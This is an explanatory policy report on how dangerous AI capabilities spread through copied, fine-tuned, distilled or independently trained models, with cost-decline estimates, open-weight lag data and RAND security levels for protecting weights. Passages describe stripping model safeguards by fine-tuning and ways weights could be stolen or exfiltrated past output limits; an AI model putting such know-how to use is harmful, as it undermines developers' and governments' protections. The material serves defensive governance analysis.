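# Controlling AI model weights and controlling independent development of dangerous AI capabilities

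## What separates copying a dangerous model from rebuilding one?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Together with the code that runs them, they make up the working model, and anyone who can read the file that stores them can copy it. Governments and AI companies worry about such copies because some models can now help a person break into computer networks, and may soon help someone make a pathogen. Another developer can also train its own model to do the same things without ever seeing the original file. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent this. Limiting who may train models could, but it wouldn't stop people from using a copy that had already leaked. Both kinds of control cost money and restrict people who mean no harm, so it matters in practice how far one can replace the other.

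### How developers make and run a model

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of connected processing units. Each connection has a weight that sets its strength. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) or similar chips. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers measure the effort as training compute, the total number of calculations, counted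 in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more selective set of examples, usually with far less computing power. Developers use it to turn a raw model into a useful assistant and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Other people can use the same technique to undo the refusals.

Inference is running the finished model. A user sends a question, and the computer calculates an answer from the model's weights without changing them. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which makes them better at hard problems but means each answer takes more computing.

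Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student's developer needs the teacher's answers but not its weights. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, fine-tuned smaller models on reasoning that its large R1 model had written out.

How much of this an outsider can do depends on what access the developer gives. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only through a hosted service, such as an app or a programming interface (API). Some developers also sell fine-tuning through the API without releasing the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Such a model may not be fully open source, because the developer often keeps the training code and data private.

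### Which capabilities count as dangerous

Help with cyberattacks is the least hypothetical of the dangers. Bengio and colleagues report that security analyses by AI companies have found criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in their operations. Open-weight models also have this ability. In October 2026, *Data Insights*, published by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, reported that the best open-weight model matched the level the best closed models had reached on its index of cyber skills six to seven months earlier.

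For biological weapons, the evidence comes mostly from tests. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. That August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The top models on that test, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A high score does not show that a model can help someone build a weapon, and OpenAI also reported that versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability.

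Automated AI research differs from the other dangerous capabilities because a model that does it well need not hurt anybody directly. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) still counts it as dangerous, because his definition covers models that could cause catastrophic harm, models that could substantially help someone develop such a model, and models that someone could modify into either. The definition is broad, and Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. But the reasoning holds up. A model that can do AI research can discover better training methods just by running, so whoever copies it also gets help building the next one, which makes copying and rebuilding harder to separate for this capability.

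### Four routes to the same capability

Someone who wants a capability that another developer's model has can obtain that model's weights, modify weights that are already available, train another model to imitate the original's answers, or train an equivalent from scratch.

| Route | File of weights | Chips | Data | Skill | Access to a service | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Yes, by download, sharing, leak or theft | A few to a few dozen, to run the model | None | Modest for a download, high for theft | No | A download record or signs of a break-in; after that, little |
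| Modify available weights | Yes, unless a host sells fine-tuning | Few | As little as a few dozen examples | Modest | Only for closed models | None outside the user's own machines, or a job in the host's records |
| Imitate from outputs | Not the teacher's | More than for running, far fewer than for frontier pre-training | The teacher's answers, in quantity | Considerable | Yes, or a copy of the teacher | Accounts and queries in the host's logs |
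| Train independently | No | 10,000 to 100,000 for a frontier model | Very large collections | Scarce | No | Concentrated chips, supply-chain records, power use, sites visible by satellite |

Once people have downloaded a model, they can copy, alter, host and share it without the developer seeing. A hosting site can take the file down, which stops many casual users, but it can't remove copies people have already downloaded. If someone stole closed weights, the developer would lose control of them in much the same way. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

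*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that a few dozen training examples can be enough to remove a model's safeguards within minutes. A published model's refusals are therefore weak protection against a determined user, even if they stop other users.

Imitation usually depends on a service someone else runs, so the host has a chance to notice it, though queries made for distillation can look like any others. People disagree about whether imitation counts as copying or rebuilding.

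Independent development means training a new model without another developer's weights or outputs, but few projects fully meet that definition. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, and found that final training runs took only a small share of research computing at all three. Much of the rest goes on finding out what works. Epoch AI argues that a company behind the frontier can skip a good deal of that work because it can pick up ideas from publications and rumour and train on data that frontier models generate. Followers therefore avoid most of the leader's failed experiments. A developer can also combine routes, for instance by downloading an open-weight model and fine-tuning it on a closed model's answers.

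### A terabyte against 100,000 chips

Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but that "only a few GPUs" can then run it. Epoch AI estimates that training takes tens of thousands of GPUs and running each copy takes a few dozen. By either estimate, running a copy takes far fewer GPUs than training the model. The weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

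Kimi K3, a larger model, allows a check on these numbers. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published its weights in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (nearly all of them weights). *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called it the largest open-weight model to date and reported that it ranked third in one independent evaluator's tests, behind two closed American models. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) lists eight of its GB300 chips as the test hardware for K3.

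Older chips can also run K3. A user's report on Moonshot AI's page at Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, describes running it on 16 H200 GPUs in two machines. The weights take up about 1.56 TB, which is too much for eight H200s with 141 GB of memory each, but split across 16 they take up about 98 GB per chip. The user had to fix two setup problems and abandon one piece of software that mishandled memory, after which the server started in about 13 minutes.

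Barnett's training figures are somewhere between 600 and 12,500 times as high as 8 or 16 chips. This comparison is crude, since the training figures are not for K3 and the chips differ. It also leaves out time. Training occupies chips for weeks or months, while copying 1.56 TB over a one-gigabit office connection would take about three and a half hours. The gap narrows for any fixed level of ability, because the cost of reaching that level keeps falling.

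A few GPUs can run the model cheaply, but only slowly and for few people. The user with 16 chips got about 17 tokens (word fragments) a second for a single request, and about 147 a second in total across 54 simultaneous requests. A developer that has just finished training a model can run it on the whole training cluster. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that this would allow millions of simultaneous copies.

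How much protection the need for chips provides depends on the danger. A person who wants advice on growing a pathogen may need only one slow copy of the model. An automated research programme, or a hacking campaign against thousands of targets, needs more chips because it requires many copies or long runs. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* concludes that if more of a model's performance comes from computing at the time of use, securing the weights becomes somewhat less valuable and access to chips matters more. "Somewhat" seems right insofar as a copy running on 16 GPUs still works.

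### Why a rule on one route can miss the others

The same figures can support quite different policies, and Barnett takes them as a reason to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Once such a model exists, containing it means watching even small clusters, which is far more work than watching a limited number of giant ones. Deleting the model does not solve this, because ordinary training leaves copies and saved checkpoints on many machines, and a government that erased them all could not prove it to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

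But the fact that copying a model is so much easier than rebuilding it is also the best argument for guarding weights. If rebuilding takes 10,000 GPUs and copying takes a portable drive, guarding the file well keeps the capability from everyone who lacks the GPUs, at least until someone publishes an equivalent model or the cost of rebuilding falls. That includes nearly all criminals and many states, but not a rival laboratory with its own data centre.

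Withholding a model's weights does not always prevent others from removing its safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites experiments in which researchers used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from both Llama-2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model whose owner sold fine-tuning through its API. The paper argues that restricting open weights therefore addresses one version of the problem but leaves the underlying weakness in place. That is true, but a company that hosts a model can still refuse a suspicious fine-tuning job or close the account, and nobody can do either once the model has been downloaded.

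*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists several measures to use together against the spread of models. They include security for weights and, separately, security for algorithmic insights, meaning the knowledge of how to train better models. The paper also lists controlled access for a limited set of users, restrictions on open release, models that run only on particular hardware, and models that resist fine-tuning toward new dangerous abilities. A hardware lock might prevent a thief from using stolen weights, but it would not prevent a competitor from training a similar model after learning the method from a former employee.

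The same ambiguity arises in law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, then lifted the order by the end of the month (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) asked whether the export was the weights, the act of inference or the capability itself. A control on weights would cover a stolen file but not a customer's queries, and a control on queries would do the opposite. A control on the capability would have to cover a developer who built it independently.

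Whether copying, modifying, imitating and rebuilding a model need separate controls depends partly on who the controls are meant to stop. A small group with a few rented GPUs faces different obstacles from a state with its own data centres, so a measure that stops one may barely slow the other.

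## What does it cost to rebuild a capability, and how fast does the cost fall?

A small group that can't afford to train today's best model may be able to train an equally capable one in a few years, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. Most published estimates say this cost falls by a factor of about 3 to about 60 each year. If a capability costs $500 million today, a group with $1 million would have to wait nearly six years to afford it at the slowest of these rates, or eighteen months at the fastest.

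### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A frontier target moves with the best current model, as when a government wants to know how close the leading companies are to human-level AI. A fixed-capability target stays at one level of ability, such as enough to help a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage.

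Each year's best model costs more to train than the previous year's, because developers keep adding computing power to get ahead of each other. But once someone has reached a level of ability, reaching it again gets cheaper, because later developers have better algorithms, better data and cheaper chips.

Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5× a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and at that pace the largest models of 2030 would take roughly 3,000 times more compute than today's. Spending has also risen. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in the whole of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though much of this presumably pays for serving customers.

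Two models in Epoch AI's data illustrate the opposite trend. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek trained V3.2, released in December 2025, with an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth as much. Yet V3.2 scored 146 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, while GPT-4 scored 126.

Toner compares this with a world in which a bomb takes less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner expects any attempt to keep a fixed AI capability from terrorists indefinitely to similarly become more invasive and less effective over time. Chip export controls can't stop someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement. They have a much better chance of limiting how many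 players can build a frontier cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips.

Some people reply that the frontier is what matters even for misuse, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner accepts this for some cases. The argument seems more convincing for hacking, where a better model can find and fix a flaw before attackers exploit it, than for pathogens, where people still have to make and distribute a vaccine.

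### How fast the computing requirement falls

Researchers usually express the fall in required compute as a yearly factor. At 3× a year, a score that takes 900 units of training compute now will take 300 next year and 100 the year after.

The 3× figure comes from a 2024 study by Epoch AI researchers that covered language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training. It became the standard number, and other estimates seemed to support it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it alongside a guess of about 4× by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. But the interval around the 3× figure was always wide, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of the estimates, gives a 95% range of 1.5× to 64×.

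*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a newer estimate, which rests on a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. On the paper's scale, k is 0.168 and b has been rising by 0.297 a year. The natural logarithm of the compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which means the compute itself falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6×. The least certain input is k, and fitting it to three different families of models gave yearly factors from 1× to 50×. Using only the models with the best algorithms for their time raised the central estimate to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

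Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to avoid the equation in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several score thresholds on a public index of AI ability, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The slope is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that threshold. Across thresholds, the median was 16× and a weighted mean was about 60×. Scher expected a 20× fall in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

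This method is easy to understand, but some of the lines rest on only two or three models. For one threshold, the estimated rate was about 30,000× a year. Epoch AI's review gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later and took a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that gives a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. Nobody thinks algorithms improve that fast. Grok 4's developer probably used an unusually large amount of compute to reach its score, which made GPT-5 look unusually efficient by comparison.

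Scher answered a version of this objection by removing two models that critics considered wasteful, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The weighted mean dropped to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×, so the median is the better figure to use. Two remaining problems make the fall look faster than it is. Newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks themselves, and reasoning models get part of their performance from extra computing at the time of use, which a count of training compute leaves out.

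The old figure of 3× a year is probably too low for present purposes because it excludes everything developers do after pre-training. In its review, Epoch AI gives a best guess of about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, but warns that its guess might be different on another day. 10× seems a reasonable central figure for catching up by any available means.

### Where the savings come from

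A developer working alone might not get the full 10×. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that algorithmic progress is only about 1.6× a year when the data and model size stay the same. If the overall rate is close to 10×, most of it must come from other sources.

Better data is the most likely source of the savings. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter heavily and add text written by other models. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so a follower who can't query someone else's model would have to train a teacher first.

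Scher included distilled models, reasoning that followers will in practice use whatever exists. That makes sense for estimating how soon a capability will spread, but it makes the 16× and 60× figures a poor guide to independent development, which excludes distillation. It is unclear how much to correct the figures, because some studies tried to leave out distilled models and still found very fast progress.

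The savings from better algorithms may also depend on how much computing a developer uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the earlier LSTM networks. In small experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of better algorithms might have reduced the computing needed by only 20×, less than the 32× gain that Moore's law would give over the same time.

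This result suggests that part of the measured fall came from companies scaling up a few good ideas, so a group that stays small shouldn't count on getting the industry's rate. It doesn't establish that small groups gain little from algorithmic progress, because 10¹⁶ FLOP is hundreds of millions of times less than DeepSeek used for V3.2, and the paper has to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to reach runs of 10²³ FLOP. Anyone rebuilding a model today would also start with a transformer.

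Barnett concludes from the range of 3× to 60× that regulators would have to keep lowering any legal limit on training compute, and that the limit would stop working if one consumer GPU could train a dangerous model.

### The price of running a given capability

Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell 5× to 10× a year on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, with similar but less certain results for software engineering. The estimates use the lowest available prices for many models between April 2024 and November 2025. Each price was multiplied by the number of tokens the model used on the benchmark, because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer.

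Part of that fall comes from competition squeezing profit margins. To isolate the technical part, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which have thin margins because any company can offer the same model, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining fall was about 3× a year. The fall was also much faster for high scores than for low ones. On the science questions, it was 31× a year in the top band and 1.7× in the bottom band. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model was best rose 3× to 18× a year, so Toner's distinction applies to using models as well as to training them.

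A more recent figure from Epoch AI, published in September 2026, puts the fall in the price of AI at 13× a year. Both this figure and the 5× to 10× range describe how fast prices fall for customers using an existing model, so they should not be used to calculate the cost of rebuilding one. They are relevant to a group that has obtained or rebuilt a model and now needs to run it.

### How long a group would have to wait

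Suppose that a capability costs C to build today, a group has a budget of B, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the cost is C divided by r to the power t. The group can afford it once that equals B, so the wait in years is:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

The table sets C at $500 million, in line with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading system from scratch. These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

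| Group's budget | Wait at 3× a year | Wait at 10× a year | Wait at 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 2.1 years | 1.0 years | 0.8 years |
| $10 million | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| $1 million | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 2.1 years |
| $100,000 | 7.8 years | 3.7 years | 2.8 years |

The wait grows only with the logarithm of the starting cost, so a higher starting cost adds relatively little time. If the true figure were $1 billion, the wait would grow by less than eight months at 3× a year and less than three months at 20×. The yearly factor matters much more. For the group with $1 million, moving from 3× to 20× shortens the wait by about three and a half years.

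The formula leaves out several factors, some of which shorten the wait and some of which lengthen it. Falling chip prices shorten it. If Moore's law makes computing 32× cheaper over a decade, that is about 1.4× a year. Combined with a 10× annual fall in the computing requirement, this cuts the $1 million group's wait from 2.7 years to about 2.4.

Data and staff mostly keep the total cost from falling as fast as the cost of computing. Nothing suggests that the salaries of good engineers fall 10× a year. If a project needs $2 million for staff and data whenever it starts, a group with $1 million will never be able to afford it, however cheap computing gets. A newcomer also has to pay for at least some failed experiments on top of the final training run. The yearly factors describe the world's most efficient developers at each date. A small group would learn their methods later, and might never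 learn the ones that companies keep secret.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The companies that publish open-weight models have much more than $1 million, and they trail the frontier by months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average capability lag of around three months as of October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

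The difference between three months and four may just be measurement error. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, has an ECI score of about 152, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159 that includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150, released in August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (158, released the same month as Kimi K2.6). Errors in different models' scores are probably correlated to some extent, which would make comparisons between models somewhat more reliable than this range implies.

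*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, which use a different index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. When Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, the lag was only 64 days. A lag counted this way grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so it is smallest on the day of a release. Raschka's release-day lags for earlier models include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

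A model can be only a short time behind the leader and still score much lower. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 points on another index, compared with 65 for the leading closed model. A jump by closed models widens the gap in points immediately but starts to show up in the lag in days only later.

The lag for hacking seems to be longer than the overall average. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

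AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2.

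Other measurements of hacking ability land in the same region. The six to seven months that Epoch AI found in October was for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months by the group Lyptus Research. Kimi K3 is a useful warning against applying a general lag to a particular danger. It was about three months behind overall when its weights came out, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest closed models at hacking. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

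One can also do without the indexes and check when a particular ability first appeared in an open-weight model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish without human help. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI had also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking. For this ability, Toner's adaptation buffer, the time defenders have before an ability becomes widely available, was at most about five months.

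Lags also tend to be longer on tests that evaluators write themselves. On Epoch AI's test of visual reasoning, which uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind in September 2026. One explanation is that developers tune their models to well-known public benchmarks and can't do so as easily for an unusual one. But this is only one test of one skill, and the measured lag depends on the test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that using a single set for all models is a mistake. An old test that every recent model passes can't show a lag between them.

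### Why a lag isn't a rebuilding time

The lag of four or seven months doesn't measure how long a competitor needs to rebuild a capability independently. One reason is that the lag starts at a closed model's release, and the company may have had the model for months by then. *Interconnects' GLM-5.3*, from a newsletter on AI research, argues that American companies spend months testing before release while Chinese companies keep improving their own models and publish quickly. If so, the leaders are ahead by more than any of these figures.

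The followers also had help from published methods, released weights and in some cases a closed model's answers. Epoch AI's data may show roughly how much compute this saves. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 after an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one-eleventh as much. If the compute needed for a given score fell 10× a year, it would have fallen only about threefold in that time, and at 60× a year about sevenfold. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, the scores aren't quite equal, and OpenAI may not have trained GPT-5 especially efficiently, so the comparison doesn't show how Moonshot AI used less compute. But a developer starting without any help from others' work should expect to pay more and take longer.

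For a rich company, though, the lag may overstate the time needed, because it counts only models with published weights. Companies that keep their weights private also rebuild each other's capabilities. According to the same data, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models scoring between 155 and 156 on February 5, 2026. Google released one at 157 two weeks later, and Meta reached 155 in early April. The best open-weight model that April still scored about 152. These companies hire from each other and read each other's papers, so they aren't fully independent, but none of them needed to steal weights to reach this level within about two months of the others.

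The lag could change even if developers' skill doesn't. Tom's Hardware reports that it may grow to as much as nine months for Chinese models, because the US government has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American companies have made distillation harder. This is a forecast, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still only about three months behind in early December. If the lag does grow, it will be some of the best evidence so far of how much the followers' speed depended on rented chips and on distilling other companies' models, although the two effects will be hard to separate because both restrictions arrived together.

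## How are closed weights stolen or leaked, and what prevents it?

A group that would have to wait years to train a model could run it within days if it obtained the weights. Developers of closed models try to prevent this by controlling who can access the weights and how much data can leave their computers. These measures work much better against some thieves than others.

### Who might take the weights

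The most widely accepted framework comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and national security officials, and listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights. Many are threats to any company, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords or a forgotten copy on a badly protected server. Others involve bribing or extorting people, or getting a spy hired. Attackers can also break into a building or tamper with equipment before it is delivered. RAND includes distillation too, although it uses a model's answers and doesn't involve taking the weights themselves.

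Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations. Defending well against one method doesn't make up for being vulnerable to another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to an employee with a grudge.

RAND then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
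|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encryption, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, hardware login keys for staff, outside testing |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
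| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, eight layers |

A layer counts as independent only if it would hold after all the others had failed. SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much priority the attacker gives the operation. SL4 covers operations that leading states can run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the handful they care about most. SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably feasible only for state-level attackers, so a company that has planned only for criminals may not have considered them.

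### Fewer copies and fewer people

Each extra copy of the weights gives a thief another place to attack, and a thief will target the least protected one. At SL2, researchers may copy weights to other servers inside the company. Some copies may go untracked, but the same security rules apply to all of them, so the company has to either block copies that would break the rules or search for them regularly. At SL3, researchers can no longer make their own copies. The company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines not used for less secure work, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve any new copy. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which wouldn't meet even SL2.

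The next step is to stop people from handling the weights file. Most staff need to use the model but not read its weights, so the company can route access through software that allows only a few functions. For example, a customer sends text and gets only text back, while a researcher fine-tuning the model sends training signals and gets results. Security staff have to review each function, because someone might be able to reconstruct the weights by using a harmless-looking one many times. For work that needs full access, RAND suggests a sealed room with no network connection, where nobody may carry a storage device in or out.

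At SL3, RAND would let 100 people run their own code on the weights under a limit on output, 50 use the sealed room and 20 make copies. Some of its experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Restricting access makes it harder to debug a model or study its inner workings, since many popular tools for doing so need to read all of the weights.

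### Keeping weights encrypted while the model runs

Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent across a network. But the chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the computer could then read them. Confidential computing deals with this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read.

The protected area generates an encryption key that never leaves it, and the company stores the weights encrypted with that key. Before running any program, the hardware checks that the company has reviewed and signed it. The program then decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the answer. An intruder who had taken over the surrounding computer would see only encrypted data going in and answers coming out.

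RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this would be a major improvement. In 2024, however, the versions for GPUs were immature and didn't protect against someone physically tampering with the chip. Two years later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still found gaps. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relied on a protected area in the computer's main processor for part of their security, and commercial products still didn't account for physical attacks. Current chips also can't stop an intruder from combining several approved operations to get weights out. New security features take years to develop, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to start asking chipmakers now.

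### Limiting how much data can leave

Limiting the rate of outgoing data helps even if an intruder has got past every other defense. The weights are much larger than a model's normal output, so a low enough limit makes stealing them very slow. The time needed is the file size divided by the permitted rate. For a 1 TB (1,000 GB) model, RAND's suggested limits give the following times.

| Limit on outgoing data | Amount per year | Time for 1 TB to leave |
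|---|---|---|
| None, on a one-gigabit connection | 3.9 million GB | 2.2 hours |
| 400 KB an hour (an SL3 example) | 3.5 GB | 285 years |
| 1% of the weights a year (SL3) | 10 GB | 100 years |
| 5% of the weights a year (SL4) | 50 GB | 20 years |
| 50 GB a month (SL5) | 600 GB | 20 months |

The limits get looser as the levels rise because they cover different things. The SL3 figures apply only to researchers who run their own code on the weights. SL4's limit applies to every continuous connection between the protected machines and the outside world. SL5 keeps that limit and adds another for everything that leaves an isolated network, including discs that people carry out with several colleagues' approval.

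Compression shortens all these times, so RAND advises setting limits as though the file were at most a tenth of its real size.

How a company divides the allowance also makes a big difference. RAND suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB a month and capping the number of accounts at, for example, 50. One dishonest researcher would then need 83 years to take out 1 TB. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, which a patient state might consider worthwhile.

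At SL3, a company can enforce its data limit in software. SL4 calls for a hardware limit, such as a cable that can't carry more data, because an intruder who controls the software could raise a software limit.

The main drawback of output limits is that they also restrict the data sent to paying customers. Text takes up about four bytes per token, so a limit of 50 GB a year allows around 400 tokens a second, which might be enough for a research team. A service that wrote 17 tokens a second to each of a million people would use up the year's allowance in about 12 minutes. RAND allows a company to draw the boundary around each machine separately, which would give every machine its own allowance, but an intruder who controlled many machines could combine their allowances. RAND's experts argued heatedly over output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while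 others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both views seem partly right, because the limits suit a model that only a company's own staff use but are very hard to apply to a popular chatbot.

The SL5 standard avoids this problem by not giving the public access to the model. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research, where the best model would be worth more working inside the company than serving customers. The model would run in "weight enclaves", closed-off parts of a network that has no outside connections. To save outgoing bandwidth, an enclave could send on the model's conclusions without its long chains of reasoning.

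This also constrains training. Each enclave has to sit in a single facility, and any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. That could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which companies might otherwise do to get enough chips. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question.

### How secure the leading developers are

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts them at roughly SL3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters couldn't verify the story. None of these sources is a published audit, but they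 agree fairly well and suggest that the leading developers have advanced at most one level in eighteen months.

ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports responses from Anthropic and OpenAI in which neither company claimed a particular level of security. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and that protecting the most powerful models required cooperation with government. OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

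A company can meet some requirements of a security level above its overall rating. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it allowed only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. It also reported limiting outgoing data, but it enforced that limit through its network, while SL4 requires hardware enforcement.

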